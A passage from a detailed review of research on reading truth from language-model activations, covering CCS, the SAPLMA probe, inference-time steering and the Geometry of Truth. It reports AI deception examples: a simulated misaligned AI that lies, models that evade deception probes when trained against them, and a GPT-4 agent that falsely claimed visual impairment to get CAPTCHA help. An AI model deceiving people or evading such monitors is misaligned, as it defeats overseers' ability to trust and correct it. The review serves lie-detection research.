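Even if GPT-n represents truth, it will presumably also represent what a human would say, and that feature can satisfy the CCS conditions just as well. This was the remaining worry, and Burns's response to it rests on four further hypotheses:

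1. GPT-n consistently represents only a few "truth-like" features. It may be useful to track whether a claim is true and whether people would believe it, but rarely whether Bill Gates in particular would.
2. Researchers can find all of these features. Once CCS has found one direction, they can search for another that also has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
3. One of the features is whether the statement is actually true, as far as the model can tell.
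4. Researchers can identify that feature without labels.

Burns usually imagined that one to three bits of information would be missing at the last step, leaving two to eight candidates to choose from. He thought that even ten missing bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different.

Suppose the only candidate features are human opinion and the model's belief. To tell them apart, Burns proposed asking the model questions on which people have no opinion, such as whether a particular thousand-digit number has an odd number of prime factors. He credited the idea to Beth Barnes. The human-opinion feature should give a probability near 50%, while the belief feature should give one near 0% or 100% if the model can work out the answer. Researchers could then identify the belief feature and use it on other questions.

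A commenter objected that people are often confident and wrong, especially when someone is deceiving them. For example, a person watching doctored footage of the SmartVault would be sure that the diamond was safe. Burns replied that researchers choose the test questions and can use only those on which people have no view. The commenter accepted that this might work, but raised the possibility of a model that performs well in training and later produces only the activations that match human beliefs, which would violate Burns's opening assumption.

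Another commenter suggested putting the candidate features through more logical tests. If a feature marks both "P" and "P implies Q" as true, it should also mark "Q" as true. A superhuman model's own beliefs would probably pass more of these tests than its representation of human beliefs, since people are inconsistent.

The third candidate Burns considered was "what a misaligned AI system would say". GPT-n might represent this because its training data describes such systems, just as it can represent the views of a fictional villain. Researchers would then have two sets of answers, one from the model's beliefs and one from the simulated misaligned system, without knowing which was which. The two sets would differ exactly where the simulated system lies. Burns supposed that lying takes deliberation, so the simulated system's representations should contain some trace of when it is about to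 lie. Researchers could try to predict the disagreements from each set of representations, and the set that gave better predictions would belong to the simulated system.

This is the closest the post comes to a procedure for detecting lies, and the lies are told by a character that the model simulates. According to a footnote, this character would probably not be "aware" of the proposal. Detection would be much harder if the model itself were lying and knew how researchers planned to catch it.

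### Could there be too many candidates?

All of this depends on there being few truth-like features, and one commenter argued that there could be astronomically many. In a model with three activations that stores one fact in each, the first fact could have the activations (1, 0, 0) and its negation (−1, 0, 0), with the other two facts following the same pattern. Any direction made of ones and minus ones would then be perfectly consistent, because it would give every fact the opposite score from its negation. But it could still score some facts lower than their negations. The direction (1, −1, 1), for example, gives the first fact a score of 1 and its negation −1, but gives the second fact −1 and its negation 1.

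There are eight such directions with three activations and 2ᵈ with d activations. Choosing one in a model with several thousand activations would take several thousand bits, instead of Burns's one to three.

The commenter did not think that real models store facts this way. They thought it more likely that a model groups facts, for instance into those that Democrats believe and Republicans don't, and that many combinations of such groups would look like truth. Another participant replied that a model cannot contain exponentially many features, because it has a limited number of parameters. But CCS accepts any direction with a low loss, whether or not it is a feature the model uses.

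The same commenter proposed a method that would not require identifying which direction represented the model's own view of the truth. Researchers could raise an alarm whenever any sufficiently consistent predictor distinguished a proposed action from obviously good ones. If the model's view of the truth was among those predictors, the alarm would catch every action that the model knew to be bad. There would also be false alarms, because the predictor of human opinion would trigger the alarm when people wrongly thought an action was bad.

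Early evidence on the search was mixed. *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find* reports that repeated runs of CCS found many accurate directions, but removing a single direction, the difference between the average true and average false activations, reduced both CCS and supervised probes to chance accuracy. The many directions therefore seem to have each captured part of the same information, so listing them would not produce a set of rival perspectives.

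### The stated odds

Christiano was "very excited about future work" on the question, but he thought Burns was wrong about how supervised and unsupervised methods differ. He argued that if a model represents truth very simply, for example as a single direction, a probe trained with labels should also find it, because an honest answer would be much easier to compute than any of the cheating strategies in the 2021 report. If the representation is complicated, both kinds of method would have trouble finding it. He thought consistency was mostly useful as a check on the result. Burns largely agreed, but hoped that combining enough constraints, logical and otherwise, could identify truth even where its representation was not especially simple.

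The exchange produced these estimates:

| Who | Proposition | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Burns | GPT-n will represent truth much as current models represent truth-like features, or will be easy to modify so that it does | About 75–80% |
| Christiano | Reporting the truth is simpler for a model than using its knowledge to give whatever answer training rewards | "better than even odds", at least for some time past human level |
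| Christiano | Burns's conjecture holds for subhuman models trained on human text | "more likely than not" |

Burns wrote that most of his 75–80% probability came from the option of modifying the model. That leaves less than 40% for the case in which GPT-n represents truth in the right way by default. This dependence on modification matters for lie detection because a developer can freely prompt or retrain a cooperative model, but a deceptive one might respond by hiding what it knows.

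Burns guessed that Christiano might put the chance that the method would scale at 60%, and wasn't sure how much they disagreed. Christiano's doubts were about the step from knowledge to language. He was much less clear on why a model that understood things people don't would represent sentences about them in a simple way. He also wanted to know whether the methods would work on systems like Go programs, which never learned from true sentences. Burns said he was working on that kind of question. Yet Christiano also wrote that something "kind of crazy" would have to happen for every approach in that part of the post to fail. He studied such failures because he preferred worst-case research, which did not mean he expected them.

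The estimates also cover only the first part of the plan. Researchers would still have to find all the truth-like features and choose the right one, and Burns gave no odds for those steps. His probability for the whole plan can't have been higher than his probability for the hypothesis it rests on.

### Did CCS close half the gap?

Christiano was less impressed than Burns by the paper's results. He found it unsurprising that a probe could match zero-shot accuracy, because a model that outputs an answer presumably has something very like that answer in its activations. He cared about how much more accurate the probe was than the model's own answers. He estimated that CCS covered "about half of the gap" between zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy of logistic regression, the supervised probe.

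The figures that Burns and colleagues published are lower. Averaged over the five models other than T0, plain zero-shot accuracy was 62.8%, CCS reached 71.2% and the supervised probe 83.7%:

(71.2 − 62.8) / (83.7 − 62.8) = 8.4 / 20.9 ≈ 40%

With calibrated zero-shot answers, the share falls further:

(71.2 − 67.2) / (83.7 − 67.2) = 4.0 / 16.5 ≈ 24%

Christiano's estimate of "about half" is a generous rounding of 40% and doesn't fit 24%. The calibrated comparison is also fairer, because normalisation gives CCS much the same advantage as calibration gives the model's own answers. Only T5, at 49%, comes close to the estimate. The shares for UnifiedQA, DeBERTa and GPT-J are between 18% and 26%, and RoBERTa's is negative.

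Christiano warned against reading too much into the gap. A probe trained on labels learns not only which answers are true but also what the task is, such as whether a dataset's makers would file an article about a software company under business or technology. The supervised score may therefore overstate how well the model would do if it answered honestly. On the other hand, a linear probe misses anything the model represents in a more complicated way, so a high score would not settle how much the model knows.

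Burns didn't dispute the estimate. He said he would also have expected the activations to contain features close to the model's output, but had expected to need labels to find them. He also agreed that the paper gave little evidence about whether future models would represent truth linearly on questions beyond human knowledge. The two agreed more here than the tone of the post suggested. Christiano's view that the results were weak evidence for the central hypothesis is more convincing given the lower figures.

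Burns concluded more broadly that unsupervised methods were "surprisingly powerful and underexplored". A method that Wen and colleagues developed in 2025 gives that view some support, since it was competitive with training on human labels on tasks involving common misconceptions, mathematics and judgements of helpfulness. But it does not use a truth probe, and people can label all three kinds of task.

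### What happens when developers train against the probe?

Another commenter was uneasy about relying on regularities that neural networks merely happen to have, and thought a method built on them would probably not be "robust enough to optimize against". The commenter said optimization pressure could arise if developers used the probe's output as a training signal or if the model learned to manipulate its own "thoughts", and considered the first more important.

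The two-number model used earlier to explain linear probes illustrates the danger. The false statement "Rome is the name of a country" had the activations (2, 5), and the probe gave it a 0.27 probability of being true. Suppose developers penalise the model whenever it asserts something that the probe rates as false. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer making the claim. It can also avoid the penalty if its activations shift to (2, 3), which raises the probe's output to 0.73, so the model still makes the false claim but the probe no longer flags it.

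Burns conceded that his proposal, as stated, would not withstand optimisation against it. He was not much bothered, partly because the problem without optimisation was a natural part of the larger one and easier to make progress on. He also thought that solving it might by itself provide something like a trustworthy superhuman oracle, which could help researchers build more robust methods. He said he had ideas for a full solution but did not describe them. The commenter thought a fragile method could still be a useful test as long as nobody trained against it too hard.

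Later experiments support the concern. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 paper listed by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes training models against deception detectors in a realistic coding environment. Some models' internal representations changed in ways that evaded the detector, and other models produced deceptive text with justifications that got past it. But combining the detector's penalty with a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour could suppress the evasion. Developers may therefore be able to train against a probe, but they can't assume that a model is more honest because the probe flags it less often.

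### From the post to OpenAI's research agenda

Burns went into more detail in an interview with the podcast *The Inside View*, published in January 2023. He said that every scary story about AI involves systems that deceive people, because developers could just ask an honest system whether it was planning something dangerous. He expected a misaligned AI to be aware, in some sense, of when it was lying, and its activations to reflect this. He said there might be a neuron for "Am I in deceptive mode?", or the signal might be so spread out that reading it would take a medium-sized neural network.

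This prediction goes beyond the post, where the liar was a simulated character, but it is only that the information exists, and it doesn't include a method for extracting it. To train a network to read the signal, researchers would need examples of the model lying, or some unsupervised substitute that Burns did not specify. A reader of the interview objected that people often deceive others by first deceiving themselves. Similarly, the reader argued, an AI might sincerely pursue its developers' goals until a hidden part of it detected that the AI was powerful enough to stop, and until then there would be no lie for a probe to find. The reader granted that the AI would need an unusual ability to modify itself.

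By the end of 2023 Burns was working at OpenAI, whose alignment team had been "very excited about the paper", according to a later review of his post. In July OpenAI had formed a "superalignment" team to work on controlling systems smarter than people. Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, interviewed its co-leader that month. Burns (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, previewed the team's first paper in a talk on 9 December and introduced it as "a new research direction for solving alignment". CCS had tried to do without supervision, but the new paper studied whether a strong model can learn the right lesson from a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels.

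The team was still interested in funding work on lie detection that December, when it invited outside researchers to apply for grants. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* listed interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, among the priorities and included the question "can we use this to e.g. build an AI lie detector?"

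## What did "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" propose?

Burns presented CCS as a prototype that was not ready for applications. Four months later, in April 2023, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) proposed a probe that could run beside a language model and mark or delete its false sentences. Amos Azaria of Ariel University in Israel and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University called the probe SAPLMA, for "Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations". It is an ordinary supervised probe, and they built it to catch errors rather than lies, despite the paper's title.

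### Why would a model write what it can tell is false?

Azaria and Mitchell argued, as Burns did, that a model needs some notion of truth to predict text well. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" may well be followed by a statement that this is a misconception, whereas "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by a sentence about other planets.

They gave three reasons why such a model would still write falsehoods. First, it writes one token at a time and can't take any back. Given the opening "Pluto is the smallest", GPT-4 finished it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false because other dwarf planets are smaller. Second, there may be so many correct completions that each is less likely than a single wrong one. Third, models often pick the next word at random, in proportion to its probability, and sometimes pick a bad one.

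The Pluto case comes closest to the title's claim that a model knows when it is lying. The model's activations may mark the sentence as false, but only after the model has chosen the words, so this is more like a slip of the tongue than a lie. Other cases resemble lying even less. For example, a model that has written "Tiztoutine has a population of" must produce some number, and if it never learned the figure, it can only guess.

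### The dataset and the classifier

Azaria and Mitchell found no suitable dataset of simple statements on several unrelated topics, so they made one with 6,084 sentences. For five of the six topics, they started from a table of facts, such as a list of chemical elements and their properties. They turned the rows into true sentences, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false ones by using the value from another random row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For the sixth topic, they asked ChatGPT for well-known scientific facts and their opposites. Two people checked these statements, and the researchers dropped 48 that at least one of them had questioned.

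Azaria and Mitchell ran every sentence through two 32-layer models, Meta's OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, and saved the 4,096 activations of one layer at the last token. Their classifier is a small neural network that takes these activations as input and has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. A final sigmoid gives the probability that the sentence is true. The network has about 1.1 million trainable parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe on the same activations, so it could do much more computation of its own.

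Azaria and Mitchell guarded against this by training the classifier on five topics and testing it on the sixth. When they also trained it on randomly shuffled labels, it fitted only 62.5% of its training data, compared with 86.4% for the real labels, and they concluded that it could not memorise everything. The test on the held-out topic is better evidence, since the classifier passed over the data only five times and might have memorised more with longer training.

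| Held-out topic | Statements | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | LLaMA2-7b, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | 81.3% | 92.2% |
| Inventions | 876 | 72.7% | 89.4% |
| Chemical elements | 930 | 62.0% | 69.4% |
| Animals | 1,008 | 60.6% | 77.7% |
| Companies | 1,200 | 81.2% | 86.6% |
| Scientific facts | 612 | 68.2% | 82.5% |
| **Average** | | **71.0%** | **83.0%** |

These results are from the best of the five layers the researchers tried (16, 20, 24, 28 and the last). The last layer did worst on both models, with averages of 64.5% and 71.1%. The best-layer averages are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best layer using the test results. They suspected that the models had read more about cities and companies than about elements and animals, which would explain the differences between topics.

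OPT-6.7b did little better than chance when asked directly whether statements were true. With three or five labelled examples in the prompt, it was right 53.7% of the time. Comparing the probability it assigned to a statement after "It is true that" and after "It is false that" gave 55.9% accuracy. An identical classifier trained on the activations of BERT, an older Google model, reached 54.3%, so the wording of the sentences didn't reveal which were true.

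The prompting results are harder to interpret. A small model that scores near 50% may be bad at the question format, so its score is weak evidence of what it would assert in ordinary use. Azaria and Mitchell also ran the prompting tests only on OPT-6.7b, so their best result, 83% on LLaMA2-7b, can be compared with the BERT classifier but not with LLaMA2-7b's own answers.

"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" showed that its classifier, SAPLMA, measured something other than how likely a sentence was. OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a probability almost 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates", presumably because people often write the first sentence. SAPLMA gave the first a truth score of 0.03 and the second 0.62.

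### Sentences the model wrote itself

SAPLMA is meant to judge sentences that the model writes, so Azaria and Mitchell also collected 245 of these. They gave OPT-6.7b a true statement, let it write the next sentence and discarded anything that wasn't a factual claim. Three people checked the claims online and found 48.6% of them true. Azaria and Mitchell trained SAPLMA only on the original dataset, using all six topics.

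| Layer | Accuracy | Accuracy with tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55.7% | 65.0% |
| 20 | 60.3% | 65.9% |
| 24 | 61.3% | 69.9% |
| 28 | 63.6% | 71.3% |
| Last | 61.9% | 70.5% |

Accuracy was about 60%, which the authors acknowledged was "not as promising" as on some of the original topics. SAPLMA rated about 70% of the sentences as true. If that share also holds for layer 28, a filter would have missed roughly 70 of the 126 false sentences. The authors suggested that the classifier might be accepting anything plausible, and that some sentences were not clearly true or false. For example, the judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but it is true in winter.

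They therefore used 30% of the sentences to choose a stricter threshold, about 0.88 for layer 28, and tested on the rest. This raised the accuracy to about 70%, but it requires someone to label a sample of the model's own output first. The best layer had also changed from 20 to 28, and they had no good explanation for this. A developer who had picked the layer using the original dataset would have got 66% accuracy even after tuning the threshold.

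When the researchers asked GPT-4 to label the same sentences true or false, it got 84.4% right. For anyone who only wanted to check the facts in OPT-6.7b's output, asking GPT-4 worked better than reading the activations.

### A filter for present use

Azaria and Mitchell nonetheless proposed running their classifier while the model writes, which is feasible because it needs very little computing power. If the classifier classified a sentence as false, the system could flag it for the user, or delete it and write another after lowering the probability of the words in the deleted sentence. They argued that it was better to delete or flag a true sentence than to promote false information.

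The abstract refers to the method's "practical applicability in real-world scenarios", and the conclusion says that it can "filter out incorrect information before it reaches the user". The paper also describes a planned experiment in which one group would use a filtered model and another an unfiltered one, to test whether the filter increased trust and understanding. Nobody had yet run such an experiment or shown that a filter that misses many errors would make people's trust more justified.

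They judged CCS by the same practical standard and called it "unsuitable for running in practice on statements generated by an LLM". It requires rephrasing each statement as a question and running two versions through the model, which is indeed awkward for a live filter. They also objected that CCS needs training data on the same topic as the test, which is hard to reconcile with Burns's finding that it transferred between datasets with almost no loss. Finally, they compared its gain of about 4% over zero-shot answers with their own gain of nearly 20%. But their zero-shot baseline never exceeded 52%, while Burns's averaged 67%, and a baseline near chance is much easier to improve on.

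"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" lists several limitations that affect the proposed filter. The filter labels a statement true or false, when it might be more useful to know whether the model is sure. Raising the threshold or requiring several classifiers to agree might help, but a higher threshold would need calibration. The experiments covered only English, and the classifier could inherit a model's biases, for example about ethnic groups. The most important limitation is that the activations for each sentence were collected separately, so the method wasn't tested on the multi-sentence answers chatbots usually give. In those answers, the activations at the end of one sentence also carry information from earlier ones, some of which may be false. The paper suggests subtracting the activations recorded after the previous sentence, but doesn't test this.

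### From April to October

Azaria and Mitchell worded their claim more confidently in the October 2023 revision. In the April abstract, they wrote "we hypothesize" that a model's internal state can reveal whether a statement is true, and in October they changed this to "we provide evidence". The change had some basis, since the first version covered only OPT-6.7b and the second added better results on LLaMA2-7b. They also changed the model's "internal notion" of accuracy in the conclusion to an "internal representation".

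"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" became more cautious about sentence probabilities between its April and October versions, first stating that they do "not provide much valuable information" and later that they are "not useless". The October version also added the criticism of CCS and a separate limitations section. Both versions have the same title and include the promise to filter out false information.

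### Where are the lies?

Azaria and Mitchell mention lying only in the title of the published paper. They describe models generating false information in a confident tone, and put words such as "believes" and "knows" in quotation marks. They did not instruct or train any model to mislead. The statements in the main dataset came from tables and ChatGPT, and the 245 others were OPT-6.7b's most probable continuations of a true sentence.

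Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues also distinguished lies from false statements in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023). They counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. They described the classifiers of Burns and of Azaria and Mitchell as separating correct statements from false ones. Their own detector uses a suspected liar's answers to unrelated yes-no questions, not its activations. They tested it on models they had instructed or trained to lie.

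Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined the idea that a model is being deceptive when a probe gets a question right but the model's output gets it wrong. They compared linear probes with the outputs of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three datasets. In most disagreements, either the probe or the output was unsure. Confident disagreements in which only the probe was right were common only on CREAK, a dataset of claims written by crowdworkers. GPT-J's answers on CREAK were right 50.4% of the time, and the authors thought a better prompt might well change these results. They attributed most mismatches to "different prediction pathways" within the model, not to an intention to give wrong answers.

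### What does the classifier track?

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) replicated the original results in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, with accuracies of 71.1% for OPT-6.7b and 82.8% for LLaMA2-7b. But they objected that making false statements with values from random rows produces absurdities such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". They rebuilt five topics using false values that were plausible according to the models' own outputs, and left out facts that the models didn't seem to have learned. Classifiers trained on the original sentences scored 65% and 74% on the rebuilt topics at the best layers.

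"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" then trained and tested the classifier on the models' own answers to trivia questions. It posed each question ten times and kept those that the model got right about half the time. The classifier's average accuracy was between 55% and 59%, depending on the layer and the model, and tuning the threshold did not help. The test is hard because it includes only questions the model answers inconsistently, but those are also the questions for which a user would most want a filter.

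One explanation is that the activations show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true. *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* (2025) stated that "LLMs do not encode truthfulness in their hidden states". In the published version, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026), Cheang, Chan and colleagues wrote that internal states "mainly" reflect recall.

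They divided false answers into those with no basis in anything the model has learned about the subject and those that follow a strong but misleading association, such as giving the city where a celebrity became famous as their birthplace. They trained probes to separate each kind from correct answers and measured the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing). On LLaMA-3-8B, a probe on the last token scored 0.93 for baseless answers but only 0.69 for misleading associations. On Mistral, the scores were 0.92 and 0.63. Information about the subject reached the last token just as strongly for misleading associations as for correct answers. The lower scores are still above chance, so the later wording fits the results better than the first.

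This also suggests another explanation for the 2023 scores. A model has probably learned an association between hydrogen and 1, but is much less likely to have learned one between hydrogen and 34. A classifier that detected only familiar associations would do well on such pairs without tracking truth. As a filter, it would catch wild guesses but miss plausible errors, which are the most likely to fool a reader.

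Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested the same dataset and classifier design on newer models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's AUC was at least 0.96 on the original sentences. It fell when the researchers added typos, rearranged the words into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated the sentences into French or Spanish. They retrained the classifier on each altered version, so they attributed the drop to the model's representations rather than to the classifier failing to transfer. Negation was an exception. Classifiers trained on ordinary sentences fail on negated ones, but retraining solved the problem.

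Probes still often score highly on standard benchmarks. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUCs of at least 0.997 for SAPLMA-style probes on one set of questions and answers, and between 0.904 and 0.925 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Scores evidently depend heavily on which falsehoods a test contains. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, still includes SAPLMA as a point of comparison, in a version trained on examples labelled "correct" or "hallucination".

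## Do models have a direction for truth, and do they use it?

A probe can be accurate even if the model never uses the information that the probe reads. The probe scores from Burns and from Azaria and Mitchell therefore didn't show whether the activations they had read affected what a model writes. Two papers from 2023 tested this by changing a model's activations along a candidate truth direction and measuring how its answers changed. The June paper presented this steering as a way to make models more truthful, and the October paper used it as evidence that the direction was related to truth.

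### Probes on attention heads

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) probed smaller parts of a model than earlier researchers had. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head outputs a short vector, which the layer adds to the token's activations. LLaMA-7B, the model they studied most, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and they trained a separate linear probe on every head.

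For training data, the researchers used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. They joined each question to its several true and false answers one at a time, which gave 5,918 pairs, and recorded the head outputs at the last token of each pair. Probes on many heads did no better than chance. The probe on the best head, the 18th in the 14th layer, was 83.3% accurate. A single probe on all the heads reached only 84.4%, so one head held nearly as much usable information as the whole set.

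Li and colleagues reported that LLaMA-7B's own answers were 40 percentage points less accurate than the probe, and described this as a gap between "knowing" and "telling". In the abstract, they concluded that models "may have an internal representation of the likelihood of something being true". They went further in the introduction, where they suggested that training gives a model "a world model of real-world truths, even when its output indicates otherwise".

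The 40-point gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's overstates how much the model knew but failed to say, because the two accuracies measure different tasks. The probe classifies answers that someone else wrote as true or false. TruthfulQA has an average of 4.1 false answers and 3.2 true ones per question, so a probe that labelled every answer false would be right about 56% of the time. The model has to write its own answer, a task with no such baseline. Unlike the model, the probe was also trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers.

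A probe may learn something peculiar to the benchmark it was trained on. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on TruthfulQA with a Llama model. It was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where asking the model whether an answer was correct gave 63%. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that when models generated the answers themselves, a baseline using ten features of the visible text matched or beat probes on the activations. A high probe score is weak evidence of hidden knowledge if a baseline that uses only the text does as well.

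### Steering a model towards the truth

Li and colleagues then tried to close the gap by steering. They ranked the heads by probe accuracy and kept the best 48. For each of these, they calculated the average output for true answers and for false answers, and took the direction from the false average to the true one. While the model was writing, they shifted the head's output x in that direction at every token:

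x′ = x + ασθ

Here θ is the direction, scaled to length one, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and α is the number of standard deviations to shift by. The paper uses α = 15. If σ were 0.2 and θ were (0.6, 0.8), the method would add (1.8, 2.4) to the head's output for every question.

Because the shift in activations never changes, developers can store it in the model's parameters, and it adds almost no computation. It also contains no information about any particular question, so it can help only if it makes the model generally more likely to use what it has learned or more careful about what it asserts.

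TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer, so its main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Alpaca and Vicuna, in the table below, are versions of LLaMA that other researchers had trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Truthful answers | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 30.5% → 43.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% |
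| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% |

The abstract presents Alpaca's rise from 32.5% to 65.1% as a gain in truthfulness, but those figures are combined scores for truthfulness and informativeness. The distinction hardly matters for Alpaca, but it does for Vicuna. Judging by Vicuna's combined and truthfulness scores, its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%, so part of its gain in truthfulness came from giving fewer informative answers. Li and colleagues acknowledged this trade-off and suggested that users choose the intervention's strength according to how much they want to avoid false answers.

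Steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Vicuna's loss rose from 2.63 to 3.36, so it gave the correct next token about half as much probability as before, although Li and colleagues called the increase in loss relatively low. On LLaMA-7B, putting worked examples in the prompt gave a better combined score (49.5%) than steering (43.5%), and using both gave 51.4%.

A few results suggest that the method did more than make a model avoid answering. With the settings from TruthfulQA unchanged, LLaMA-7B improved on three multiple-choice tests, where a model can't score by declining to answer. Its score rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on a test based on real Google queries, from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on a broad exam-style benchmark. On TruthfulQA's own multiple-choice questions, however, it rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%.

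Li and colleagues offered the technique for improving answers rather than for catching lies. They did suggest looking for alternatives to training on human ratings, since deception might be the best way for a model to please its raters. But they defined truth narrowly, as avoiding common human misconceptions, and did not claim to understand what the shift did inside the model. They presented the technique, which requires access to a model's activations, as one part of a more comprehensive approach, and did not claim that it was "anywhere near sufficient for ensuring truthful answers".

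They also compared directions for steering LLaMA-7B, and the direction a probe learned for classifying answers was evidently not the best one for changing them. Steering along the probe's weights raised the combined score from 30.5% to only 34.8%, while steering along the direction between the average activations for true and false answers raised it to 42.3%. A direction from CCS gave 33.4% and a random one 31.2%.

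### Simple statements and a simpler probe

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) were more directly interested in lies. They wanted a technique that could determine whether a model believes any given statement to be true. To show why this matters, they gave the example of a GPT-4 agent that needed a person's help with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. The agent wrote in its private notes that it should not reveal it was a robot, then told the person that it was visually impaired.

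They thought that confusing test data had muddied earlier results, so they wrote statements that were simple, unambiguous and uncontroversial.

| Dataset | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China (false) | 1,496 |
| Spanish words | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor" (false) | 354 |
| Larger than | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four (true) | 1,980 |
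| Smaller than | The same kind of comparison, reversed | 1,980 |
| Both, and either | Two city statements joined by "and" or "or" | 1,500 each |

They also made negated versions of the first two sets. They drew the countries in the false statements in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones, so that a probe couldn't learn, for example, that sentences ending in "China" are usually true. Marks, who speaks Spanish, removed ambiguous translations by hand.

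Marks and Tegmark also used a dataset of 10,000 passages unrelated to factual truth. Each ended in either the most likely or the 100th most likely next word according to LLaMA-13B, their main test model. A probe trained on these passages learns to recognise likely text, which let them check whether the truth probes were doing the same. Likely text can be false. For example, the model's top prediction after "China is not a country in" was "Asia".

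When they reduced the activations at layer 12 to the two dimensions along which they varied most, the true and false statements in most datasets formed visibly separate groups. Their probe, which they called a mass-mean probe, uses this geometry directly. If μ⁺ is the average activation vector of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones, then:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ and p(x) = σ(θ · x)

The sigmoid function σ, introduced earlier, gives the probability p, and x is the activation vector minus the dataset's average activation. The probe requires no training and uses the same difference-of-means direction that had worked best for Li and colleagues.

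An invented example shows why it might be better than an ordinary linear probe. Suppose a model has two activations, and an unrelated feature, such as the size of the city in the sentence, pushes both up or down together.

| | Small city | Medium city | Large city |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statement | (−1, −2) | (1, 0) | (3, 2) |
| False statement | (−3, −2) | (−1, 0) | (1, 2) |

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, finds the direction (1, −1). Subtracting the second number from the first gives 1 for every truth and −1 for every falsehood, so this probe is always right. The truths average (1, 0) and the falsehoods average (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). This direction is a worse classifier here, because it gets the small-city truth and the large-city falsehood wrong. But adding it to the numbers for any false statement in the table gives the numbers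 for the true statement above it. A step along (1, −1) would change both the truth value and the size of the city.

Marks and Tegmark corrected the classification errors for statements from the same dataset by replacing θ · x with θ · Σ⁻¹x, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within the two groups. This tilts the dividing line to account for the unrelated feature. They showed that, under mild assumptions, the result matches logistic regression on average. They used θ · x on other datasets, where the unrelated feature may behave differently.

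### From numbers to Spanish

Probes often transferred extremely well between these datasets. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were at least 95% accurate on Spanish translations, whichever method produced the probe. Probes trained on city statements and their negations averaged 86% accuracy across the test sets with the difference of means, 84% with CCS and 73% with logistic regression. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text generally did poorly.

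But the directions found in different datasets were not always similar. Those for "larger than" and "smaller than" were almost opposite, and those for city statements and their negations were roughly at right angles, a failure critics had already noticed in other probes. Marks and Tegmark considered three explanations. The model might have no truth direction, only other features that correlate with truth. It might have a separate truth direction for each type of statement. Or it might have one truth direction alongside features that correlate positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in another.

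*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) favours the explanation that models do represent truth, but that probes trained on narrow data can pick up other features that correlate with truth only in that data. For instance, a feature for the size of the first number would tend to be high in true "larger than" statements and low in true "smaller than" ones. A probe trained on one set could rely on this feature and fail on the other, while a probe trained on both would have to find a different feature. Training on opposites gave better results, which fits this explanation, but that different feature could still be something closely related to truth rather than truth itself.

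### Changing the model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark called a probe's successful transfer to new data "a lax standard of evidence". The probe might rely on some other feature that accompanies truth in both the training and the test data. Even a probe that predicts truth accurately may detect something the model does not use to produce its answers. But if changing the activations along a direction changes the model's answer, the direction must at least overlap with something the model uses.

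In their experiment, a prompt listed five statements about Spanish words, each followed by the label TRUE or FALSE. The model then had to label a sixth statement, such as the claim that "uno" means "floor". While LLaMA-13B processed the prompt, the researchers changed its layer-10 activations at the sixth statement's last word and full stop. They added a multiple of a truth direction if the statement was false and subtracted it if the statement was true.

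The table shows how far the average verdict moved towards the wrong label. Negative numbers mean that the model favoured the right one.

| Source of the direction | False statements: P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) | True statements: P(FALSE) − P(TRUE) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | −0.45 | −0.55 |
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Cities, difference of means | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.39 | 0.18 |
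| Cities and negations, CCS | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Cities and negations, difference of means | 0.43 | 0.79 |
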